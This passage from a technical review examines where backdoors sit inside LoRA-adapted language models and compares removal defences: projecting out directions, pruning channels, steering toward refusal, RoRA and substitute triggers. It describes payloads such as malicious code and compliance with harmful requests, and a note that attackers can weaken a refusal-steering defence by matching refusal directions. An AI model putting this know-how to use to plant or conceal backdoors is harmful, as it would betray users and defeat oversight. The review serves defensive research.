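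Ablation supported the conclusion for German but not for French. Removing the shared heads made the models noticeably worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, so a defence that removed them would damage ordinary German too. Removing them had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it.

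Their results agree with the three-stage account about where the model reads the trigger. In all three model sizes, the trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The two studies differ about what happens next. In the 8B model, Lasnier and colleagues found influential heads in layers 17, 27 and 30, while Kulumba and colleagues attributed most of the effect to the last feed-forward module. The studies used different comparison prompts and scores, which may explain the disagreement. The layer 17 head may also account for the unexplained attention effect in Kulumba and colleagues' study.

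In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) also found signs that different triggers share mechanisms outside Gaperon. When they trained a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B to ignore a trigger that switched its output to German, a separate trigger for French also stopped working. Training on clean text alone did not have this effect.

### Suppressing and evoking the switch through single features

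In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower intervention than corrupting a whole vector. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and it is active when the sum includes it.

They tested whether each feature detects the trigger and whether it controls the language switch. A good detector is active on triggered prompts and inactive on ordinary text and translation requests. They measured detection with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. A feature controls the switch if zeroing it suppresses the switch, or if adding its direction to prompts without the trigger causes the switch. The table gives results for layer 15 of the 8B model, about halfway through. Each value is the best from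 several dictionaries, so the values in a row may come from different dictionaries.

| Trigger | Vector analysed | Best F1 | Switch evoked without trigger | Fall in switching after zeroing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Full vector after the layer | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
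| German | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Full vector after the layer | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Every one of the six rows has a feature that detects the trigger perfectly, but only features of the full vector controlled the output. The full vector includes everything earlier layers have added, whereas the other two rows for each language cover only what layer 15 adds. A feature that detects the trigger perfectly may therefore be useless for removing the backdoor.

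In the best French case, the model switched language on 82% of triggered prompts with the dictionary in place, and on 3% after Antoun and colleagues zeroed the selected features. One feature accounted for 67 points of that 79-point drop. After the intervention, 89% of outputs were in English, which looks much less destructive than corrupting the whole position. But language identification doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, and Antoun and colleagues did not test the edited model on ordinary tasks. They also chose the best of many dictionaries, so a new attempt would probably do somewhat worse.

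The German results are stranger, because zeroing features suppressed the switch completely but adding them never caused it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model knows too little German for one direction to cause the switch. But they also found a feature, in a dictionary trained without any triggered text, that switched clean prompts to German 93% of the time, which counts against this explanation. The failed features may instead indicate that a trigger is present without specifying the language. In the dictionary behind the best French result, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and German triggers.

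By layer 31, features reflect the output more than the trigger. The best French detector there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on such prompts, and it mainly promoted common French words. Zeroing the selected features barely changed the switching rate, which was 71% before and 77% after. An auditor who looked only at the last layer would find clear traces of French, but nothing to edit that would stop the switching.

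### An earlier case for feed-forward modules

The Gaperon studies attribute reading the trigger mostly to attention, but an older study, Lamparth and Reuel's *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), pointed to feed-forward modules. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a small 24-layer model, to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase. They replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over other inputs. Their ASR is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to the outputs, so it isn't comparable with the rates above.

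| Layer, counted from 1 | ASR, attention replaced | ASR, feed-forward replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None replaced | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Replacing either module in layer 1 broke the model's ability to produce language, so the zero there is weak evidence about the backdoor. In layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, the feed-forward modules clearly mattered more than attention. Replacing modules after layer 8 had little effect.

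This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Kulumba and colleagues restored feed-forward outputs only at the last position of the prompt. Early feed-forward modules might process the trigger's words at their own positions before attention moves the result to the last position, which the test would have missed. The backdoor in Lamparth and Reuel's tiny three-layer test models also needed attention, but fine-tuning did not have to change the attention modules.

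They repeated the fine-tuning with one feed-forward module frozen, which tests where training has to install the backdoor rather than where it acts. ASR fell from 0.29 to 0.14 when the frozen module was in layer 2, and to between 0.12 and 0.14 when it was in layer 13, 16 or 22. Freezing a late module therefore weakened the backdoor as much as freezing an early one, although ablating the late modules had had little effect. They report one result for each setting, so some of the reduction could be due to variation between training runs.

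Lamparth and Reuel also suggested that LoRA confined to attention should resist backdoors better than ordinary fine-tuning. Defenders can't rely on this, because Liu and colleagues' attention-only adapters had an attack success rate close to 100%.

### Several depths for one trigger

For the French trigger in the 8B model, the layer that seems to carry the backdoor depends on the test.

| Intervention | Where it has a strong effect |
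|---|---|
| Restore the vector at the last position | Rises through layers 3 to 7 |
| Restore one attention head | Layers 17, 27 and 30 |
| Zero selected features of the full vector | Layer 15 and much of the first half |
| Restore one feed-forward module | Layer 31 |
| Corrupt the last position | Every layer |

Layers 3 to 7 are the place to look for where the model detects the trigger. Layer 15 is a better place to try to suppress the backdoor with little damage, and layer 31 makes the final contribution to producing the French words.

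An adapter doesn't have to supply all of these steps. For example, Liu and Yan's adapter on the first nine layers could have written a signal that the unchanged later layers carried forward and turned into a tool call.

Kulumba and colleagues caution that backdoors from fine-tuning may work differently from the ones they studied. Patching a model with a layer-restricted adapter, both inside and outside the layers the adapter modifies, would show which steps the adapter performs and which the base model performs.

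## How the type of trigger and the base model change the location

Most evidence on location so far comes from studies of one trigger in one base model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, for example, Lelle patched one 1.5B classifier and named other base models as the next step. When a backdoor turns up in certain modules or layers, its location could therefore be due to the trigger, the payload or the model.

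In a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, researchers varied the trigger and kept the base model fixed. They trained LoRA adapters for CodeGen-350M-mono, a small 20-layer model that writes Python. The payload was one of three lines of malicious code. Three of the eight triggers were fixed comments of a kind programmers often write. The other five changed the code's form without changing what it does, for instance by renaming a variable. The preprint reports 61 models, but those it lists add up to 51.

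The preprint calls the comments "semantic" triggers and the changes of form "syntactic" ones, but *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "syntactic" for triggers made of explicit tokens, which would include the comments. The adapters learned the text of the comments much better than their meaning. Adapters trained on one comment each had an ASR of 89% to 95% for that comment, but only 15% to 22% for an ordinary sentence with the same meaning. "Comment triggers" and "structural triggers" are therefore clearer names.

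### Comment triggers and structural triggers

These results all use the same total amount of poisoned data. A parameter group is the adapter's update to one module in one layer, and each adapter has 80 of them.

| Measure | Comment triggers | Structural triggers |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, all triggers of one type in one adapter | 90.7% | 31.0% |
| ASR, one trigger per adapter | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| False trigger rate on ordinary code | 2.0% | 17.5% |
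| Modules that changed most | Attention output | First feed-forward matrix |
| Parameter groups restored to remove the backdoors | 10 | 5 |

In the first row, each structural trigger had fewer poisoned examples than each comment, because five structural triggers shared the data, compared with three comments. That difference doesn't explain the gap in ASR. The comments averaged 82.8% with the smallest amount of poisoned data, while the structural triggers averaged 71.2% with the largest amount, which gave them roughly twelve times as many examples per trigger.

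The 91% ASR depends on how the comment is inserted into the prompt. In a side experiment that inserted the same comments differently, ASR was only 5% to 10%.

The comment backdoors were also far more specific than the structural ones. Given one comment, an adapter produced that comment's payload 89.3% of the time and another comment's payload 0.33% of the time, a ratio of 268. For structural triggers the rates were 29.2% and 23.4%, a ratio of 1.25. Two pairs of structural triggers share a payload, so this count treats some correct outputs as confusion. The preprint calls its estimate of confusion conservative for this reason, but the shared payloads make it too high. Leaving out those pairs would raise the ratio only to about 1.3.

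Four of the five adapters trained on a single structural trigger also reacted to structural triggers they had never seen, producing the payload 35% to 55% of the time, compared with 45% to 63% on their own trigger. The preprint concludes that the adapters learned to react to unusual-looking code in general. However, it doesn't report their false trigger rate, which is how often they produce the payload on ordinary code. It assumes a rate of about 0.5% to 2%, which is what the comment adapters showed at low levels of poisoning. If the structural adapters also produced the payload on a large share of ordinary code, they had barely learned to respond to a trigger.

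The fifth adapter rarely reacted to the other four triggers, but in this test it also reacted to its own trigger only 5% of the time. The result is therefore little evidence for the preprint's interpretation that this adapter is an exception with a more distinctive trigger.

### How strong the evidence for attention is

To find where the backdoors sit, the researchers first compared the weights of poisoned adapters with those of a clean one. For comment triggers, the largest differences were mostly in the attention output matrices, especially in the upper layers. For structural triggers, the 20 largest differences were all in the first feed-forward matrix. That matrix is bigger, which tends to inflate its measured difference, but this bias applies to both types of trigger, so it can't explain the contrast between them.

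As in Lelle's classifier, large weight changes are weak evidence that a module matters to the backdoor. Restoring the changed attention groups to their clean values is a better test. ASR for the three comments was 50%, 87.5% and 65% with five groups restored, and at most 2.5% with ten, so the comment backdoors needed these attention updates. The researchers didn't restore ten feed-forward groups in the same adapter for comparison, so the backdoors may have needed those updates just as much.

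Another test suggests that the backdoors did need feed-forward modules. The researchers zeroed the feed-forward output of one layer at a time and counted the layers where this lowered ASR by more than five points. The counts for the three comment triggers were 11, 13 and 11 out of 20. Those for structural triggers ranged from 8 to 19 and averaged 12, which gives little support to the preprint's claim that structural backdoors are more spread out. With 40 prompts per trigger, a layer was counted if zeroing it lost just three successful attacks. Zeroing the first layer's output stopped all three comment backdoors, but it may also have broken the model's ability to write code, as a similar ablation did for Lamparth and Reuel. The researchers did not run the same test on attention.

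The counts of ten and five groups also don't show that structural backdoors are easier to remove. If CodeGen's feed-forward part is four times as wide as the model's vectors, as is usual, five feed-forward groups contain 25% more adapter parameters than ten attention output groups. When the researchers zeroed entire layers of the adapter instead, the three comment backdoors fell below 5% ASR after one, three and four layers, while the structural ones took five.

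A fixed-text trigger doesn't always put the backdoor in the attention modules either. Liu and colleagues' deletions and Lelle's patching both suggested that feed-forward modules carried the backdoor for short, fixed-text triggers. Their models were larger and had a gate matrix, which CodeGen lacks, and their payloads were different.

### Code quality

The preprint reports no loss of benign performance for either type of trigger. The clean model's exact-match score against the reference code was 0.200, and the poisoned models scored between 0.190 and 0.208. On BLEU-4, which measures overlap with the reference, the clean model scored 0.327 and the poisoned models scored between 0.316 and 0.343. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, stayed the same.

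These tests could miss a lot of harm. Only 25% of the clean model's outputs were valid Python, compared with 26.5% to 38.5% for the poisoned models, and nobody ran the code to check that it worked. The structural adapter in the table also put malicious code into about one in six ordinary outputs. A user would consider each of these a failure, but one extra line hardly changes a score based on overlap.

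### One payload with several kinds of trigger

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared triggers on larger chat models with a single payload, complying with harmful requests. Their triggers were a word or random string, a writing style and a sentence structure. They trained pairs of these backdoors into the same model with LoRA and measured how each trigger t changed the vector h at the last token of a request x, averaged over a set D of 50 requests:

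$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\bigl[h_\ell(x\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x)\bigr]$$

Here ℓ is the layer, and TAC stands for trigger-activated change. They then compared the changes for two triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the lower layers, similarity depended on the trigger types. From the middle layers onwards, it was usually 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

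This suggests that the trigger's form matters mostly in the early layers and the payload matters more in later ones. Similar outputs alone could produce similar vectors, so Iwahana and colleagues also tested adversarial suffixes, which are strings that make a model comply without any backdoor training. The changes caused by the suffixes resembled those caused by the backdoors less than the backdoors' changes resembled each other, even when the outputs closely matched. However, this test used only 16 prompts, and both backdoors were in the same model, which may have made them more likely to share components.

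Their removal tests support the same conclusion. Training a model to refuse when a known trigger was present also disabled an unknown trigger with the same payload, but barely affected one with a different payload.

In their data, ASR is also a flawed way to compare triggers, because it can be high before a model is trained on the trigger. Three Llama models with other backdoors complied with 82% to 86% of harmful requests rewritten in one of the writing styles before any training on that style, compared with 2% to 5% of harmful requests without a trigger. Either the existing backdoors reacted to unusual wording in general, or the rewriting made the requests harder to recognise as harmful. Iwahana and colleagues don't report how a clean model responds to that style, so readers can't tell which.

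### One intervention on several models

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied one fixed correction to the last eight layers of models with backdoored adapters. On Llama 3 8B, the remaining attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 22% to 56% across five triggers. The average ASR over the triggers also varied with the base model and the adapter's ordinary task.

| Base model | ASR left, mathematics adapter | ASR left, commonsense adapter |
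|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 71% |

Before the correction, all six averages were between 73% and 79%. The ordinary task made a difference of about 20 points on two of the models, although the attack was the same. These differences don't establish that the backdoors were at different depths, because Huo and colleagues used the same correction strength throughout, and it may have suited some models better than others.

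### Depth in three models with a tampered component

In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of depth one layer at a time. They left the language models unchanged and inserted a tampered sparse autoencoder, which replaces the vector at one layer with its own reconstruction. The results show at which single layers these models are easy to influence, but a LoRA adapter might place a backdoor elsewhere.

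The payload was a harmless extra line of code, and ASR is the share of 139 programming tasks in which that line appeared. The table averages ASR over each third of the model's layers.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Lowest single layer | Highest single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 96.5% | 91.8% | 88.4% | 84.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.3% | 92.1% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 95.0% |
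| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.6% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 50.4% | 97.8% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was highest in the early layers for Gemma and Llama, highest in the middle layers for Qwen3, and lowest in the late layers for all three. These are averages over a third of each model, and they hide large differences between neighbouring layers. In Qwen3, ASR rose from 66.9% at layer 4 to 91.4% at layer 5. Sampling error on 139 tasks can't explain a jump that large, but Ahlers and colleagues trained one component per layer, so some of it could be variation between training runs.

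Gemma's component was made for the chat version of the model, while the other two were made for base versions. Even before the tampering, Llama's component lowered the model's median pass rate on programming tasks from 67.6% to 20.1%. The depth pattern may therefore reflect the quality of the components as well as the models.

The figures in the table measure how the tampered component produced the payload on ordinary requests, without a trigger. In a second experiment, the component had to respond to one cue and ignore a very similar one. This worked reliably only in Gemma, mainly in its first ten layers, where the model behaved correctly with both cues on 95% to 99% of tasks. The figure fell to 7.9% at the next layer and was 90.6% two layers after that. The best layer reached 68.3% in Llama and 38.1% in Qwen3. A layer that can produce a payload may therefore be a poor place to make that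 payload depend on a trigger.

Ordinary LoRA backdoors without a trigger produced the same payload on 94% to 100% of 33 tasks in these three models. An adapter can change many layers at once, so it may not be limited much by where a model is vulnerable to a single insertion.

### What remains of the general rules

The rule that backdoors sit in feed-forward modules holds for several Llama and Qwen adapters. The comment triggers in CodeGen are a partial exception, since removing the attention updates was enough to stop them. The "middle layers" rule is less reliable. It fits Qwen3 in the table above but not Gemma or Llama, and Liu and Yan had already installed a fairly strong backdoor without changing the middle layers. Neither rule is reliable enough for an auditor to skip the other modules or layers of an unknown adapter.

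A rule about stages may hold up better than one about specific layers. Antoun and colleagues expect the separate roles of detecting a trigger and passing on its signal to carry over even where the layers differ. In the preprint, comment triggers changed attention patterns most in layers 3, 4 and 6, while the weights had changed most in layers 17 and 18, which hints at these separate roles.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

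To separate the effects of trigger, payload and base model, researchers would have to test every combination of the three. Three triggers (say a fixed phrase, a writing style and a topic), two payloads and three base models make 18 combinations. Training each combination three times would require 54 backdoored adapters. Three clean adapters per base model would bring the total to 63, about the number of trained adapters reported in the preprint.

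All the adapters would need the same ordinary task, modules, layers and rank. The backdoors should also have a similar ASR before they are located, because one that works 31% of the time disappears more easily than one that works 91% of the time. Each adapter would then go through the same ablations, which would remove parts of equal size from the attention and feed-forward modules in each layer band. Each would also go through activation patching and checks of benign performance and the false trigger rate. Testing the clean adapters with every trigger would show how much of each ASR comes from the trigger's wording alone.

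If the fixed phrase depended on attention in all three models and with both payloads, the trigger would be the likely cause of that dependence. If it did so in only one model, the preprint's result would probably be specific to CodeGen or models like it. Explaining why that model differs would take a further comparison, because base models from different makers vary in size, architecture and training data at once. Comparing two models with the same architecture but different training data would be a good start.

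## Removing a backdoor from chosen layers and what that costs

A defender can delete a suspect adapter, but then loses the skill it was downloaded for. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Junsheng Fu and Shuangshuang Gao tested a way to keep most of an adapter and remove only the part that responds to a trigger. They also applied it to selected layers and modules. Their comparison accounts for how much each treatment changes the adapter, which Liu and colleagues did not do when they deleted modules.

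### Projecting out one direction

A LoRA module adds the vector BAx to the ordinary output for an input x. To find the part of this vector that a trigger affects, Fu and Gao ran 12 ordinary requests through the model, with and without each of six short suffixes. They recorded how BAx changed in every module, which gave 72 changes per module. From these they computed one direction u, of length 1, along which the changes varied most. They then removed that direction from B:

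$$B' = B - u\,u^{\top}B$$

The edited module can no longer add anything along u, but its output at right angles to u is unchanged. If u points along the first coordinate and the module would have added (3, 4), it now adds (0, 4). Each module needs its own direction. Fu and Gao reduced ASR from 60.4% to 0% with separate directions, but only to 24.2% with one direction shared by all modules of the same output width. Their adapters had rank 8, so each module could add output in only eight directions, and removing all eight would restore the base model.

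The suffixes don't have to include the trigger. On an adapter with three triggers, Fu and Gao used only polite closing phrases as suffixes, and ASR for the three triggers still fell from 94% to 0%. This works because B amplifies some directions more than others, so quite different changes in the input produce similar changes in the output. With polite phrases, u had a median cosine similarity of 0.92 with the direction that B amplifies most.

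The method therefore mostly deletes each module's strongest direction, whatever that direction does. Fu and Gao applied the method to a harmless adapter that made the model give short answers. The answers averaged 56 characters before the projection and 119 after it, compared with 141 for the base model, so the projection removed about three quarters of the adapter's effect on answer length. They conclude that defenders should look for signs of a backdoor before applying the method.

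Projecting out one direction per module was enough to remove the backdoor in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and in a 1.8B model from another family. It failed on Spark-X2.6-4B, where the trained trigger worked every time both before and after the projection. Fu and Gao had to shrink the whole adapter to 30% of its strength before ASR reached zero, and they infer that this backdoor used all eight directions. The projection also failed to remove a backdoor triggered by sentence structure in the 0.5B model, where ASR was still 54% afterward.

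### Layer bands and modules at equal budget

Fu and Gao then restricted the projection to parts of one adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose 24 layers are numbered 0 to 23. The table's second column gives the size of the change relative to all the adapter's B matrices together.

| Part of the adapter treated | Change in B, full strength | ASR, full strength | ASR, equal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
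| Feed-forward modules | 54.6% | 0% | 30.4% |
| Attention modules | 21.5% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Layers 0–7 | 25.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Layers 8–15 | 32.9% | 54.2% | 66.7% |
| Layers 16–23 | 41.2% | 0% | 12.5% |
| All layers and modules | 58.7% | 0% | 19.6% |

At full strength, the results look like strong support for the claim that backdoors sit in the feed-forward modules. But treating those modules changed the adapter two and a half times as much as treating attention did. To make the comparison fair, Fu and Gao weakened every other treatment until it changed the adapter by the same 21.5%. They did this by removing only a fraction α of each direction:

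$$B' = B - \alpha\,u\,u^{\top}B$$

For the late layers, α is 21.5 / 41.2 = 0.52. With the total amount of change held equal, treating the late layers worked best, leaving an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.5%, compared with 19.6% when the change was spread over all layers.

Fu and Gao say this refutes the idea that only feed-forward modules matter, but with the same budget, treating feed-forward modules still left an ASR 16 points lower than treating attention modules. The groups also overlap, because a third of the feed-forward modules are in the late layers. The comparison doesn't include treating late feed-forward and late attention modules separately, which would show whether depth or module type matters more.

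The ASR in the table also covers more than the trained trigger. Fu and Gao combined 12 requests with 20 suffixes, only one of which is the exact trigger. The others include close variants and unrelated strings. After the equal-budget treatment of the late layers, the ASR was 12.5%, or 30 successes in 240 attempts. The exact trigger appears in only 12 of those attempts, so it could still have worked every time. Only the rows with 0% ASR rule this out.

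### When partial removal makes things worse

Treating the early layers at either strength raised ASR above the untreated 60.4%. Treating the middle layers lowered it slightly at full strength but raised it at the equal budget. Fu and Gao also report that treating only early or middle layers raised the false trigger rate from 8.3% to 66.7%. If they measured this on their usual 12 requests, the payload appeared without a trigger on one request before the treatment and on eight after it.

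They suggest that the edit disturbs how the early layers normally handle instructions, while the late layers that write the payload keep working. A loss of selectivity would also fit the results. The early part of the adapter may help distinguish the trained trigger from other text, as the early layers did in the Gaperon models. Weakening it would then make the backdoor respond to more suffixes and to ordinary requests, raising both rates without making the trained trigger more effective.

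In either case, a defender who treats the wrong layers could leave users worse off. An untreated backdoor usually activates only when an attacker supplies the trigger, but this altered one would produce malicious commands in response to ordinary questions. However, the comparison covers one adapter on one small model, and the middle-layer results at the two strengths differ by only 30 attempts. The same 12 requests recur with every suffix, so a change in how the model handles a few of them could move the rate by that much.

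An equal change in the weights also doesn't mean an equal loss of benign performance. After the equal-budget treatment of the late layers, the model's perplexity on benign answers was 29.1, compared with 24.6 after deleting the entire adapter (lower is better). So the treatment that stopped the backdoor most efficiently may have left the model worse at predicting benign answers than it would be with no adapter. Fu and Gao don't give perplexities for the other equal-budget treatments, so readers can't rank the layer bands by loss of benign performance.

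### What remains of the adapter's useful skill

A better test of benign performance uses an adapter whose skill is easy to check. Fu and Gao trained an adapter with both a backdoor and the skill of putting a fixed heading on its answers. They compared their projection with pruning, which deletes whole channels (a channel is one column of B and the matching row of A).

| Treatment | Answers in the right format | Perplexity | ASR |
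|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.2 | 25.0% |
| Project out one direction | 86% | 12.9 | 0% |
| Prune the four least active channels | 94% | 12.1 | 0% |
| Prune the two most trigger-sensitive channels | 98% | 10.5 | 4.6% |
| Delete the whole adapter | 0% | 24.6 | 0% |

The projection kept most of the skill, but less of it than pruning did. With 50 answers per row, the gap between 86% and 94% is four answers, so it could be chance. The comparison also favors pruning, because Fu and Gao chose the number of channels by checking which number worked against known triggers, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

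They attribute the loss in benign performance to overlap between the backdoor and the adapter's skill. In this adapter, the heading and the payload compete for the start of the answer, so both depend strongly on the direction that the projection removes. Removing a backdoor unrelated to the adapter's skill should reduce benign performance less.

General multiple-choice questions would not have shown this damage. On 300 questions in arithmetic, logic and code, the base model scored 38.7%, while another poisoned adapter scored 41.3% before treatment and 38.3% after. Fu and Gao compare the treated adapter with the base model and find no loss, but it answered nine fewer questions correctly than before treatment. That difference is too small to establish a loss, but the result also doesn't show that the adapter kept what it had learned.

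### How quickly the backdoor returns

An ASR of 0% means the trigger no longer works in the test, but the weights may still contain much of what the backdoor used. To measure this, Fu and Gao merged each treated adapter into its model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table gives ASR after one and two passes (epochs) through those examples, averaged over 50 new requests and three random seeds.

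| Starting point | ASR after one epoch | ASR after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One direction removed from B | 100% | 100% |
| One direction removed from both A and B | 48.7% | 100% |
| Six directions removed from both A and B | 0% | 100% |
| Base model with no adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless adapter | 0% | 42.0% |
| Six directions removed, harmless ones added | 1.3% | 43.3% |

The treated model relearned the backdoor in one epoch, while a model that had never contained it needed two, so something that made relearning easier had survived the projection. Fu and Gao therefore distinguish suppressing a backdoor from erasing it.

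The result is less alarming in practice, because an attacker who can insert poisoned examples into later training doesn't need the remains of an old backdoor. One more epoch installs the same behaviour in a clean model. These tests used only poisoned examples, so they don't show whether the backdoor would return after training on ordinary data, which would be a more serious problem for users.

Removing six of the eight directions from both matrices eliminated the head start but also removed about two thirds of B by size. Perplexity was then 24.1, almost the same as after deleting the adapter. Fu and Gao restored benign performance by replacing the six removed directions with ones from a harmless adapter, which lowered perplexity to 6.5. A harmless adapter trained on the same number of examples scored 6.1 by itself. A defender who already has such an adapter could use it instead, unless the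 suspect adapter has a skill that the harmless one lacks.

### Steering late, middle and early layers

Huo and colleagues left the adapter's weights alone and corrected the model's internal vectors while it was running. All the backdoors in their tests made the model comply with harmful requests, so the correction pushes it towards refusal. They measured a refusal direction at each layer ℓ by averaging the vectors for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. They did this in both the trusted base model and the model with the suspect adapter, and then changed the running vector h as follows:

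$$\hat h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha_b\,b_\ell + \alpha_o\,o_\ell$$

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the suspect model's refusal direction at right angles to b. Both have length 1, and the two α values set the strength of the correction. The comparison below uses Llama 3 8B with an adapter for school mathematics, which was about 71% accurate before the correction. BadNets uses a one-word trigger, and VPI (virtual prompt injection) uses a topic phrase.

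| Layers steered, 0 to 31 | ASR, BadNets | Accuracy, BadNets | ASR, VPI | Accuracy, VPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 71.3% | 77.8% | 71.7% |
| 0–7 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 8–15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16–23 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 24–31 | 22.2% | 72.3% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| 28–31 | 63.6% | 71.0% | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| All | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only steering the late layers left the model usable. Steering the middle layers stopped the backdoor but also reduced mathematics accuracy to zero, probably because the model refused everything or broke down. Steering the early layers also reduced accuracy to zero, and the ASR was 100%. The scoring probably counted any answer that wasn't a recognisable refusal as a successful attack, since a model that can't solve any school mathematics problem is unlikely to answer harmful requests competently.

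The late layers gave the best results partly because the strength of the added vector suited them. Huo and colleagues tried several strengths in layers 24 to 31 but report only one for the other bands. Vectors in a transformer usually grow with depth, so adding a vector of fixed length disturbs an early layer more, and the addition persists through all the later layers. A weaker addition in the middle layers might have stopped the backdoor without destroying accuracy, and a comparison at equal relative strength would test this. Fu and Gao's results also favour late layers, but neither study shows that the backdoor is only there.

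Applying the correction in the late layers lowered average mathematics accuracy over five attacks by only 1.4 to 2.3 points in each of three base models. The largest single drop was eight points, on Llama 3 8B, for an attack that needs several triggers at once. Another likely side effect, which a mathematics test can't measure, is that a model pushed towards refusal may turn down harmless requests that merely sound risky. Huo and colleagues don't report whether this happened, and they don't test payloads unrelated to refusal, such as an unwanted tool call.

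Their defence was also much weaker against an attacker who prepared for it. When they trained adapters to keep the refusal directions close to those of the base model, the defence cut ASR by an average of 22% of its original value, compared with 56% for ordinary backdoored adapters. A defence that attackers know about in advance therefore can't rely on refusal directions alone.

### Why clean LoRA training often leaves the backdoor

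One way to try to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on clean examples. These don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly train the model to respond differently to it. When Huo and colleagues continued training their backdoored adapters on 300 clean mathematics problems, average ASR changed by less than two points in all three base models, falling in one and rising in the other two.

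In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen analysed the related case where the backdoor is in the base model and a user trains a clean LoRA adapter on top. Earlier researchers mostly attributed the backdoor's survival to the adapter's low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the strength and direction of the update matter more, and they derive a condition for a classifier to give the right answer despite the trigger.

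Let x′ be an input with the trigger, and let c be the vector that subtracts the score of the attacker's label from the score of the right one. The model answers correctly when this margin is positive:

$$M_s(x') = c^{\top}W_{\text{pre}}\,x' + s\,c^{\top}\Delta W\,x'$$

The first term comes from the poisoned base weights and is negative, because the backdoor favours the attacker's label. The second comes from the clean adapter's update ΔW, scaled by LoRA's multiplier s. If the update favours the right label even when the trigger is present, a large enough s will overcome the backdoor. The threshold is:

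$$s^{*} = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

The two σ values are the most that the base weights and the update, respectively, can stretch a vector. The three ρ values, each a share between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the base weights favour the attacker's label (bd), how strongly the update favours the right label on clean inputs (cl), and how much the trigger can alter the update's effect (tr).

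The threshold can be high. As a hypothetical example, suppose the base weights can stretch a vector 20 times as much as the update can, and the ρ values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.15. The threshold is then 0.5 / 0.25 × 20 = 40, while LoRA's multiplier is often 1 or 2.

Luong and Chen found that the update's σ was far smaller than the base weights' throughout BERT and RoBERTa, two older text classifiers. The updates also overlapped slightly with the strongest directions in the base weights, which may include ones that the trigger uses. Luong and Chen suggest that the updates are weak partly because the poisoned models can already do the task. BERT scored 76% on one task and 86% on another before fine-tuning. But a Llama model scored only 51% on the first task, about the same as guessing between two labels, so this explanation doesn't apply to its adapter, which still had much to learn.

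The derivation assumes a minimum for the strength of the backdoor's pull towards the attacker's label, but the threshold requires a maximum, since a stronger pull would need a larger s. The formula is correct if ρ for the backdoor is the exact strength of the pull. The derivation also describes a single linear classifier, not a whole language model. It is better at explaining why small updates have difficulty removing a backdoor than at predicting when a particular model will lose one.

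Their remedy, called RoRA (regularized low-rank adaptation), changes training in two ways and then enlarges the finished update. During training it randomly drops part of the frozen weights' contribution, so the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also adds a penalty for overlap with the base weights' main directions:

$$\Omega(A,B) = \lVert U^{\top}B\rVert_F^2 + \lVert AV\rVert_F^2$$

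U and V hold the output and input directions of the base weights, and the penalty grows as the adapter shares more of them. The penalty makes sense only if U and V are limited to some of those directions. If they included all of them, it would just measure the size of A and B and would shrink the update that the other two steps are meant to strengthen. Luong and Chen report that RoRA substantially lowers ASR while keeping clean accuracy high.

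This method is for a poisoned base model. If the base model is clean and the backdoor is in the adapter, strengthening the adapter's update could also strengthen the backdoor.

### Adding known triggers to remove an unknown one

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can also use substitutes. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present Locphylax, a method that trains two new backdoors into a suspect model, using known triggers and a harmless fixed reply as the payload. During this training, an extra objective pulls the final-layer vectors for the two triggers together. They then train the model to answer normally when either known trigger is present, and the unknown backdoor usually disappears too.

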